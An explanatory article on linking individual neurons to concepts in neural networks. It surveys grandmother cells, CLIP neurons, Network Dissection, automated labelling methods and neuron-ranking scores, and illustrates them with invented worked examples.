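# Linking individual neurons to concepts, and what is missed by studying only the most important ones

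## What does it mean for a neuron to stand for a concept?

Neuron activation analysis is a way of studying artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognisers and chatbots. A researcher feeds a network many inputs, records how strongly individual units respond, and tries to name what each unit responds to, such as dogs or legal text. The work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to find out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training automatically sets the millions or billions of numbers in a network, so nobody writes its internal rules by hand. If the units had roles that could be named, people could understand the network part by part. But a large network has more units than anyone can inspect, so most studies begin with the ones that look most active, most selective or most influential. Researchers dispute how far these findings hold for the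 rest of the network.

### Neurons and their activations

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The output *a* is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and the bias. The function *f* is a nonlinearity, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is zero until the weighted inputs outweigh the bias. Interpretability researchers study neurons in hidden layers, which are between the input and the output.

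What counts as one neuron depends on the kind of network. Many image networks apply the same set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of activations called an activation map. Its values are high wherever the pattern that the weights detect occurs. Researchers call the shared weights and their map a channel, and treat the channel as one neuron. They often summarize the map by its maximum or average.

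A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its neurons sit in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and each neuron produces one activation per token. By the time a neuron processes a token, other parts of the model have mixed in information from the earlier text, so the neuron can activate on "bank" in a passage about rivers but not in one about loans.

The sign of an activation matters too. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but many recent language models multiply two weighted sums together inside each neuron, and the result can fall far below zero as well as rise far above it. Different inputs may drive the two sides, so some researchers study the positive and the negative pole of a neuron separately. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that V-shaped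 contours push one way and rounded shapes push the other. (In a ReLU network the negative pole shows only in the sum, before *f* wipes it out.)

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A concept is a category that people can name. *curve detectors* reserves "meaningful features" for those that track "articulable" properties of images, which is roughly where features and concepts overlap. The overlap may be small, because a network may track properties that no language has a word for, and many words don't correspond to any single feature.

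### Four claims in one label

According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a neuron that fires every time the input involves a dog, and at no other time, probably represents "dog". Real neurons seldom fit this pattern, which makes the phrase "this is a dog neuron" ambiguous. It can mean that the neuron responds to dogs, with a higher activation on dog pictures than on most others. It can mean that the neuron responds only to dogs, so that a high activation guarantees a dog. It can mean that an observer can tell dog pictures from the rest by the neuron's activation alone. Or it can mean that the network uses the neuron to process dogs, so that altering the neuron should change what the network does with a dog picture.

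The invented numbers below describe four neurons for which some of these claims hold and others don't. The last column shows how much the network's accuracy on dog pictures falls when a researcher ablates the neuron (forces its activation to zero).

| Neuron | Terrier | Poodle | Cat | Truck | Fall in accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 20 points |
| B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 point |
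| C | −2 | −3 | 4 | 5 | 12 points |
| D | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

Neuron A responds to dogs and the network relies on it, but it responds just as strongly to the cat, so no cut-off on its activation separates the poodle from the cat. Neuron B fires only for a dog, but it misses the poodle, so its silence doesn't rule out a dog. A search for neurons that dogs excite would miss Neuron C, but anyone who knew that dogs drive its activation below zero could use it to sort these four pictures perfectly.

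Neuron D looks like the ideal dog neuron, but removing it has no effect. This can happen because later layers give its output almost no weight, or because other neurons carry the same information and make up for its loss. The next layer receives a neuron's activation multiplied by an outgoing weight, so a high activation can have little impact if the weight is tiny. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) leave out the weight when they write, in *Understanding Large Language Models*, that a high activation corresponds to a high impact on later layers. Neuron D is a realistic case, since The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted neurons tied to particular image classes and performance hardly changed.

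Of the four claims, "only" is the hardest to establish, because it covers everything that is not a dog. Knauer and Rodner (2026) quantify it in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. For each concept on a list, they measure how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the concept is present, and rank the neuron against all the others. The neuron's surprise score for that concept is minus the logarithm of the fraction of neurons that do at least as well. Its selectivity for a concept is its surprise score for that concept divided by the sum of its scores over the whole list. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron stands out for that concept and not at all for any other.

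The measure was tried on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using emergency-department records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Most neurons were not selective for any particular code, and the highest selectivity was 0.73. A shorter list of concepts tends to raise the score, because a neuron that appears to respond only to dogs may also respond to concepts that nobody tested.

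A concept can be read from many neurons together rather than from a single one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from one layer of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. The layer therefore carries information about truth, but the probe's success does not by itself establish that the layer contains a "truth neuron" or that the model uses the information when it writes its answer.

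### One concept, several, or a share in many

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is that same V-shape neuron in InceptionV1, which people had long described as firing for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The word "seem" matters in the definition because an observer who finds two concepts in a neuron may have missed the one property they share.

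Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. If a network with 1,000 neurons gave each neuron one concept, it could represent at most 1,000 concepts, far fewer than the world contains. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent five features if, on a plot of one neuron's activation against the other's, each feature points from the centre towards a different corner of a pentagon. Features can then interfere, since two present at once can add up to something that resembles a third. If most features are absent from most inputs, this happens rarely and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. Researchers who accept the hypothesis often study features instead of individual neurons, for instance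 with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

People sometimes use the two words as if they were interchangeable, but polysemanticity is an observation and superposition one possible explanation. Take a network that represents just two features, dog and car, with two neurons whose activations can go negative:

neuron 1 = dog + car  
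neuron 2 = dog − car

Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, and half the sum of the two activations gives back "dog" exactly. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to conclude that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

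### From grandmother cells to CLIP

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing came from the study of brains. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* traces versions of it back to William James. In 1967, Jerzy Konorski proposed that "gnostic" neurons represent particular complex objects. The name that lasted, "grandmother cells", comes from a made-up story that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing every cell that responds to her, and then moves on to "grandmother cells". For decades, people used the term mainly for a view that nobody held, to contrast it with the view that a pattern across many cells represents each object.

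In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported neurons that seemed to stand for particular people. Their eight subjects were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the 80 other pictures, a few of which showed her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for images that have no set of shapes or colours in common: photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

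The researchers did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Some units responded to more than one person, and the team could show only a small fraction of what a patient might recognise. Far too many units also responded for each to have a single target. If a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things and a cell responds to exactly one, a set of about 94 pictures, the average number in the first session, would include the right one less than 1% of the time. The pictures came partly from interviews with the patients, which improves the odds, but the team still found 132 responsive units out of 993.

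Discover (2009) reports Quian Quiroga's estimate that each neuron can respond to a few dozen images, and adds that a "Halle Berry" neuron might well have fired for many pictures that weren't tested. Later reports support this. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her *Friends* co-star. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that fired for Oprah Winfrey's face and name and, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. The experiment is good evidence that these cells respond to particular people, and fair evidence that an observer could identify the person from the responses of a few cells. It cannot show that the cells respond only to those people, and because the team recorded the cells without interfering with them, it also cannot show what the brain uses them for.

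In 2021 OpenAI explicitly drew the comparison with artificial networks. Its researchers had examined CLIP, a general-purpose vision system, and found what they called multimodal neurons. One responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Others responded to famous people, art styles or regions of the world. The team judged most neurons in the version they studied to be readily interpretable.

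They also offered evidence that comes closer to showing that CLIP uses such a neuron. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and they could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding such text to the picture. But the text must have changed many other activations too, so this doesn't isolate that neuron's part in the mistake.

CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood too, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination of neurons, such as "California" and "city", that represented San Francisco. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. Even a rich catalogue of neurons can therefore miss information that the network has.

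### Which neurons, and which inputs

A complete record of a network's activations would be a table like the one above, with a row for every neuron and a column for every possible input. Nobody can fill in this table, because the possible inputs are endless and even the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has about 307,000 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore have to choose which neurons and inputs to study.

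The 2005 experiment involved selecting both neurons and inputs. The patients' doctors decided where the electrodes went, and of the 993 units recorded, the famous findings concern the 51 that responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. The team ran a screening session in the morning, then built the later sessions mainly from new views of the subjects whose pictures had made at least one unit respond. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* calls this screening crucial to finding the cells at all, and with half an hour per session, the team seems to have had little alternative. OpenAI's researchers had no such time limit with CLIP, but they also relied on the images that activated each neuron most, along with artificial images optimised to activate it.

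Which concepts we test and which neurons we examine can each change the answer. In the table of invented numbers, neuron A looks like a perfect dog detector if we leave out the cat column. Even with that column included, if we examine only neuron D, the whole network seems to be made up of perfect dog detectors.

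## How is a concept label attached to a neuron?

To name what a neuron in an image network responds to, a researcher records the neuron's activation on each image in a probe dataset, a finite set of images the researcher has chosen. Labelling methods differ in how they turn these activations into a word, a phrase or a formula, but most start by discarding nearly all of the activations.

### Looking at the top of the list

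The simplest method is to sort the images by activation and look at the first ten or twenty, which are the neuron's top-activating examples. If they all show dogs, the researcher writes "dog". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put the procedure into a formula. Let φ(*x*) be the activations of a whole layer on image *x*, and let *e*ᵢ be a list of zeros with a single 1 in place *i*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which the angle brackets below denote, leaves just the activation of neuron *i*. The researcher looks for

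*x*′ = arg max ⟨φ(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩

which is the image with the highest activation, and for the runners-up. Everything further down the list drops out. With 20 images from a set of 50,000, the label rests on 0.04% of the record.

As a control, Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e*ᵢ with a list of random numbers *v*, so that the "activation" became an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The top images for these random mixtures seemed to have as much in common as the top images for single neurons, both in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. If single neurons were the natural units of meaning, the images for random mixtures should have looked unrelated. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and not in its individual neurons.

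Szegedy and colleagues judged the resemblance only by eye. They labeled one neuron "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", but an observer who is allowed to use "or" can find a theme in almost any row of ten digits. They also pointed out that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the inputs. Settling whether neurons are special required measuring how well a label fits.

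### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used labelled pixels instead of an observer's visual judgement in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a probe dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

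The method treats each neuron as if its job were to colour in one concept. For every image, the researcher records the neuron's activation map. Then comes the cut. The researcher finds the threshold *T* that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset, enlarges each map to the size of its image, and marks the pixels where the activation reaches *T*. The marked region is *M*(*x*). If *L*(*x*) is the region that carries the label for some concept, the score for that concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

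IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both regions and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one, both summed over the images. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 200 pixels, dogs cover 300 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both. The union has 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

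The researcher repeats this for every concept and labels the neuron with the one that scores highest. Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low: if the active region and the concept region are the same size, an overlap of about 8% is enough, so a "dog detector" could have about 92% of its strongest activity on things that aren't dogs. It is still far above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of roughly 0.0025. Good detectors score much higher than the threshold. The examples on the project's website, for concepts such as dog and train, mostly score between 0.09 and 0.29, so the 0.25 in the worked example would be a strong result. The team also found that changing the threshold changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked.

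The threshold *T* has a larger effect on what a label means. All activations below it count as zero, and all activations above it count equally. The threshold also limits the score. The marked region covers about 0.5% of positions, so if sky covers 5% of the pixels in the same images, the highest possible IoU for "sky" is 0.5/5, or 0.1. Even a neuron that responded to all of the sky and nothing else could not score higher, because the method would keep only the tenth of sky positions where it responded most strongly.

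A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, but only the highest-scoring one becomes its label. A neuron that consistently tracks something Broden has no label for will still score badly.

To check the labels, the team showed people 15 image patches per neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for neurons that people had found interpretable in AlexNet's deepest convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These results suggest that the method works fairly well for objects but poorly for simple visual patterns, for which Broden has few suitable words. However, the patches came from the regions that activated each neuron most, so the raters could not tell whether a label also fit regions that activated it less.

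### Are single neurons special?

Bau and colleagues used this score to repeat the random-direction experiment without relying on human judgement. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the same AlexNet layer, in a version trained to recognise places. Each of the 256 new "neurons" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation recovers the original activations exactly. If any direction is as meaningful as any other, the number of different concepts with a detector should stay about the same.

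Fully rotating the layer's axes reduced the number of detectors by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell more the further the team turned the axes. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, and the number fell in both. To check that the rotated layer was just as useful to the network, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

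The longer paper also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose top-activating images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Inspecting only the top images can miss this difference. This is a problem for anyone who names neurons from a handful of top images, because the same procedure would also produce plausible names for arbitrary mixtures.

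I would not read the rotation test as proof that neurons are the best units to study, though.

A random rotation is a weak baseline, and directions learned from data, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, might match concepts better than single neurons do. How well neurons align with concepts also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, the number of detectors dropped markedly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for concepts to fall out of alignment with individual neurons.

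### Combinations of concepts

Network Dissection gives each neuron one concept from a fixed list, which fits poorly if the neuron responds to two concepts or to something between them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron's label became "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

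With about 1,100 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are some 12 billion possible formulas of length three. This is too many to score one by one, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They scored the single concepts, kept the best ten, extended each of these with every other concept, kept the best ten results, and repeated this up to length ten.

Across the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another image classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer formula has more freedom to fit and the search can keep a shorter one if a longer one doesn't fit better. But the longer labels sometimes correct the short ones. Network Dissection had labelled neuron 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields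 and several other sports grounds, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept.

Mu and Andreas also inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged 69% to be meaningful combinations and 31% to be polysemantic. They counted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't include. If they had counted the 28 neurons of this kind as polysemantic, the meaningful share would have been 47%.

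Beam search can also miss the best label, since a concept that scores poorly alone may be valuable in combination. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) devised a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula within the usual restrictions on its structure. It avoids checking every formula by calculating an upper limit on the score each partial formula could lead to and dropping those that can't lead to the best one. In their comparison, 10–40% of beam-search labels were suboptimal where concepts overlap, so a published formula may score slightly below the best one.

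The IoU formula also works for activations below the top 0.5%, so a researcher can mark the pixels where the activation lies between any two values and label that band. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) does this, using clustering to divide each neuron's activations into bands. When Mu and Andreas studied a language network, they counted any activation above zero instead of using a high threshold, but they left out neurons that were active on fewer than 5% of the examples.

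### Labels without labelled pixels

As Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy*, Network Dissection and compositional explanations mainly suit convolutional networks and need images in which the concepts have been outlined. Outlining is slow, and it limits the concepts to those outlined in one set of images.

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, gets around this with OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, and a picture and a phrase that match get similar lists, so it can score how well any phrase fits any picture. The researcher supplies images and a list of words, CLIP scores every pairing, and the neuron is labeled with the word whose scores best match its activations. For example, "dog" is a good candidate if the neuron is strongly active on images 1 and 2 and inactive on image 3, and CLIP gives "dog" a high score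 on the first two and a low score on the third.

In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) say the main gain is separating words from images, because researchers can now change either one freely. But CLIP's mistakes become mistakes in the labels. The comparison also uses whole images, so it can't show whether the neuron responds to a dog or to the lawn behind it.

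Labelling methods still rely mostly on strong activations. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) list CLIP-Dissect among the methods that work from a neuron's most activating images, and their own method does so explicitly. They take about 30 top images, crop each to the part that activated the neuron, average the crops' CLIP embeddings, and choose the word whose embedding is closest to the average. If no word is close enough, the neuron gets no label. Averaging removes distracting backgrounds, but if half the crops show cats and half show cars, the average may not be close to either.

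Concept induction, another method, comes from symbolic AI, the branch of AI that works with explicit facts and rules. The researcher makes two groups of images, one that activates the neuron strongly and one that activates it weakly or not at all, and lists the objects in each image. A program then combines these lists with background knowledge, typically a large hierarchy in which a terrier is a dog and a dog is a mammal, and searches for a description that covers many images in the first group and few in the second. If the first group shows kettles, plates and forks, the program might propose "kitchenware" even though nobody labelled any image with that word. Mu and Andreas's search would have produced "kettle OR plate OR fork". Concept induction uses weak activations as counterexamples, but images with middling activations are in neither group and don't affect the label.

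### Letting language models write the labels

All these methods except plain inspection choose from a list or build on one. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a procedure without a list, designed for the neurons of language models. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes its first stage. The researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, gathers the passages that activate a neuron most, and gives them to a larger language model together with the neuron's activation on each token. The larger model then writes an explanation, such as "words related to the military".

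In the second stage, a language model that sees the explanation but not the real activations predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

where *ā* and *s̄* are averages and the sums run over the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship to it.

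Suppose a neuron has the explanation "words related to the military", and its real activations on the five words of "The army crossed the river" are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0. A model using the explanation predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.97. In a second sentence, "She peeled an orange", the neuron has an activation of 6 on "peeled" and zero on the other words, but the model predicts zero throughout. Over all nine words, the correlation falls to 0.76, although the explanation is the same. If the test passages are all ones that strongly activate the neuron, like those used to write the explanation, a label can score well and still miss much of what the neuron does.

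Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the explanations reached a correlation of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons but failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues identify another weakness in the evidence given to the explaining model. A neuron may activate on one token because of an earlier one, as when it activates on "bank" only in passages about rivers. The evidence shows only where the neuron activates, so the explaining model has to infer the cause. They also defend using the strongest activations, at least for ordinary neurons, arguing that weaker ones are often noisy and unstructured. For the sparser features they study, they sample from the whole range of activations. Their defence is reasonable if the weaker activations really are noise, but this can't be checked by looking only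 at the strongest ones.

Later work kept the overall procedure but improved the model that writes the descriptions. Bills and colleagues had used a general-purpose model. In 2024 Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained one specifically to describe neurons from their activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that Choi's team also studied how the quality of the descriptions depends on the number of example passages and how activations are marked in them. A specialised model is useful when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to label, but Choi's team still started mainly from the most activating examples.

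### Testing labels on new pictures

For image networks, two methods from 2026 test a proposed label by using an image generator to make new pictures from it and checking whether the neuron responds. Earlier researchers could not easily run this test.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SIEVE, which first filters out neurons whose activation doesn't stand out clearly on any images. It then takes each remaining neuron's top 20 images, crops them to the most active region, and sorts the crops into clusters, so that a neuron can have more than one label. For each cluster, CLIP picks the two best-fitting phrases from a fixed list. SIEVE tests each phrase by generating pictures from it and calculating the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one neuron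 in ResNet-18, the candidate labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" had activation rates of 26% and 98%, so the first was probably wrong even though it came from the neuron's top images.

On ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. SIEVE's average is high partly because Ji and colleagues discard labels with below-average rates and then recalculate the average over the rest. Without this verification step, the average was 73%, which still excludes the neurons removed by the initial filter. In the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect were practically tied, each with a best score of 0.79 for similarity to the true class name. SIEVE seems to contribute mainly by discarding bad labels, and there is less evidence that it finds better ones.

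The test has its own limits. A picture of a curly dense coat will probably have a dog in it, so the neuron may be responding to the dog instead of the coat. The test also counts only activations in the top 1% as a response, so it shows whether pictures matching a label can activate the neuron strongly but provides little evidence about weaker activations.

LINE, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), runs in a loop, whereas SIEVE goes through its steps once. LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five picked at random. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that summarizes the top three, and the highest-scoring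 concept overall becomes the label. For one neuron, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop later produced "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more than either, while the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

On average, the language model proposed the winning label for 25% of neurons. For the rest, a class name from the starting list was still the best. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with older methods on the *CoSy* benchmark, which also uses generated pictures. Its main measure is the probability that a picture made from the label activates the neuron more than a control picture does, so 0.5 is chance. Across 100 neurons in each of six networks, LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84.

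LINE has an advantage on this test, because it searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the neuron, and the benchmark scores labels in much the same way. To check for this, the team gave LINE a different image generator from the benchmark's. Its scores dropped but stayed above those of the older methods. They also ran a test without generated pictures, correlating each neuron's activations across a whole dataset with a separate model's judgement of how well each image fits the label. LINE again came first overall, with an average correlation of about 0.05 against 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect, but a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to only about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

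Part of the shortfall may come from the model that judged the images, and a label for something rare can't explain much of the variation across a diverse dataset. Even so, Zaigrajew and colleagues overinterpret this result as a sign that LINE's labels fit the full range of activations. LINE searches for whatever produces the highest average activation, and they acknowledge that with a polysemantic neuron the loop may focus on one of its concepts and miss the others.

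## How do researchers decide which neurons matter?

The labelling methods above start with a neuron and look for a concept. Many studies instead start with a concept, score every neuron for it, and examine only the highest-scoring ones. Others first remove neurons that look uninformative and label the rest. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, list some of the ways researchers have shortlisted neurons, such as looking for unusually high or low variance, or ignoring "dead" neurons, whose activation is zero.

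Ideally, a researcher would look for the best set of neurons, since several may represent a concept together. But there are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 neurons from a layer of 768, so every practical method uses a shortcut, and different shortcuts favor different kinds of neurons.

### What each score rewards

This example uses invented numbers for four neurons and eight pictures, four of which show dogs. The last column gives the average rise in the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, when a researcher ablates that neuron.

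| Neuron | Terrier | Poodle | Husky | Beagle | Cat | Truck | Boat | Tree | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Poodle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Dog-leaning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |

The simplest scores ignore the concept altogether. If *a*(*x*) is a neuron's activation on input *x* and there are *n* inputs, they are

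mean: *ā* = Σ *a*(*x*) / *n*  
peak: max *a*(*x*)  
variance: Σ (*a*(*x*) − *ā*)² / *n*

The always-on neuron has the highest mean, but its output never changes, so it carries no information about the picture. The poodle neuron has the highest peak and the highest variance. Ranking by variance favors neurons whose output changes a lot, but variance also depends on scale. If a neuron's activations were doubled and its outgoing weights halved, its variance would quadruple but the network would behave exactly as before.

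To bring in the concept, a researcher can compare averages. If *q*(dog) is the neuron's mean activation on dogs and *q*(other) its mean on everything else, the score is

|*q*(dog) − *q*(other)|

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced this ranking and called it "Probeless" because it needs no trained classifier. For an attribute with more than two values, such as a verb's tense, they add up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, write the formula without absolute values, which puts a neuron whose activation falls far below zero for dogs at the bottom of the ranking instead of near the top.

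The class-selectivity index divides a similar difference by the sum of the two averages:

(*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ)

Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is the neuron's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its mean over all the other classes. For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). The poodle neuron scores 1 even though it doesn't respond to three of the four dogs. A neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) acknowledges. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the same name for a different quantity, which depends only on how few classes account for the images that activate a neuron most.

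Average precision measures how well a neuron would work as a detector for all dogs. Xavier Suau and colleagues used it in 2020 to find what they called expert units. The researcher sorts the pictures from highest activation to lowest, notes at each dog what fraction of the pictures so far are dogs, and averages these fractions. The dog-leaning neuron puts three dogs first, then the cat, then the beagle, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95. Only the order of the pictures affects the score, not the size of the gaps between activations, so a neuron that responds only slightly more to dogs than to trucks can score higher than one that responds very strongly but only to poodles.

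A neuron that carries no information about a concept scores roughly the share of examples that contain the concept. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used 400 sentences that contained a concept and 1,000 that didn't, so chance was about 0.29. They took 0.5 as the line between neurons positively and negatively associated with the concept, which is stricter than they suggest.

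A linear probe scores all the neurons in a layer together, and the researcher ranks each one by the absolute size of its learned weight *θ*ᵢ. The training minimizes

prediction error + *λ*₁ Σ|*θ*ᵢ| + *λ*₂ Σ*θ*ᵢ²

The two penalties keep the weights small, and the choice between them affects the ranking. If two neurons behave almost identically, the first penalty (L1) tends to keep one and set the other's weight to zero, while the second (L2) splits the weight between them, so each looks about half as important. Using both penalties is called elastic net. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) combines probe rankings of this kind with a label-free search for neurons whose activity correlates across several networks.

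All the scores so far depend only on activations and labels. Ablation measures a neuron's effect directly, as the loss with the neuron forced to zero minus the normal loss. It identifies the vehicle neuron as important because the network needs it for trucks and boats, even though it has zero activation on every dog. The result also depends on the inputs. On dog pictures alone, ablating this neuron would change nothing, because its activation is already zero.

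Ablating neurons one by one requires a separate run for each. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient ∂*L*/∂*a*, which is how steeply the loss *L* changes as the activation changes. If the loss followed a straight line from the current activation down to zero, the change would be the slope times the distance:

*L*(ablated) − *L* ≈ −*a* · ∂*L*/∂*a*

A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope of the output with respect to every neuron's activation. An estimate of a neuron's effect based on this slope can be far off if the slope changes between zero and the actual activation. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the slope at several points along that range.

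The scores for the four neurons are below, with the highest in each row in bold. For average precision, pictures with equal activations count together. The last row uses invented gradients.

| Score | Always-on | Poodle | Dog-leaning | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **8** | 1.25 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Peak | 8 | **10** | 7 | 2 |
| Variance | 0 | **10.9** | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means | 0 | **2.5** | 2 | 1 |
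| Class-selectivity index | 0 | **1** | 0.18 | 0.6 |
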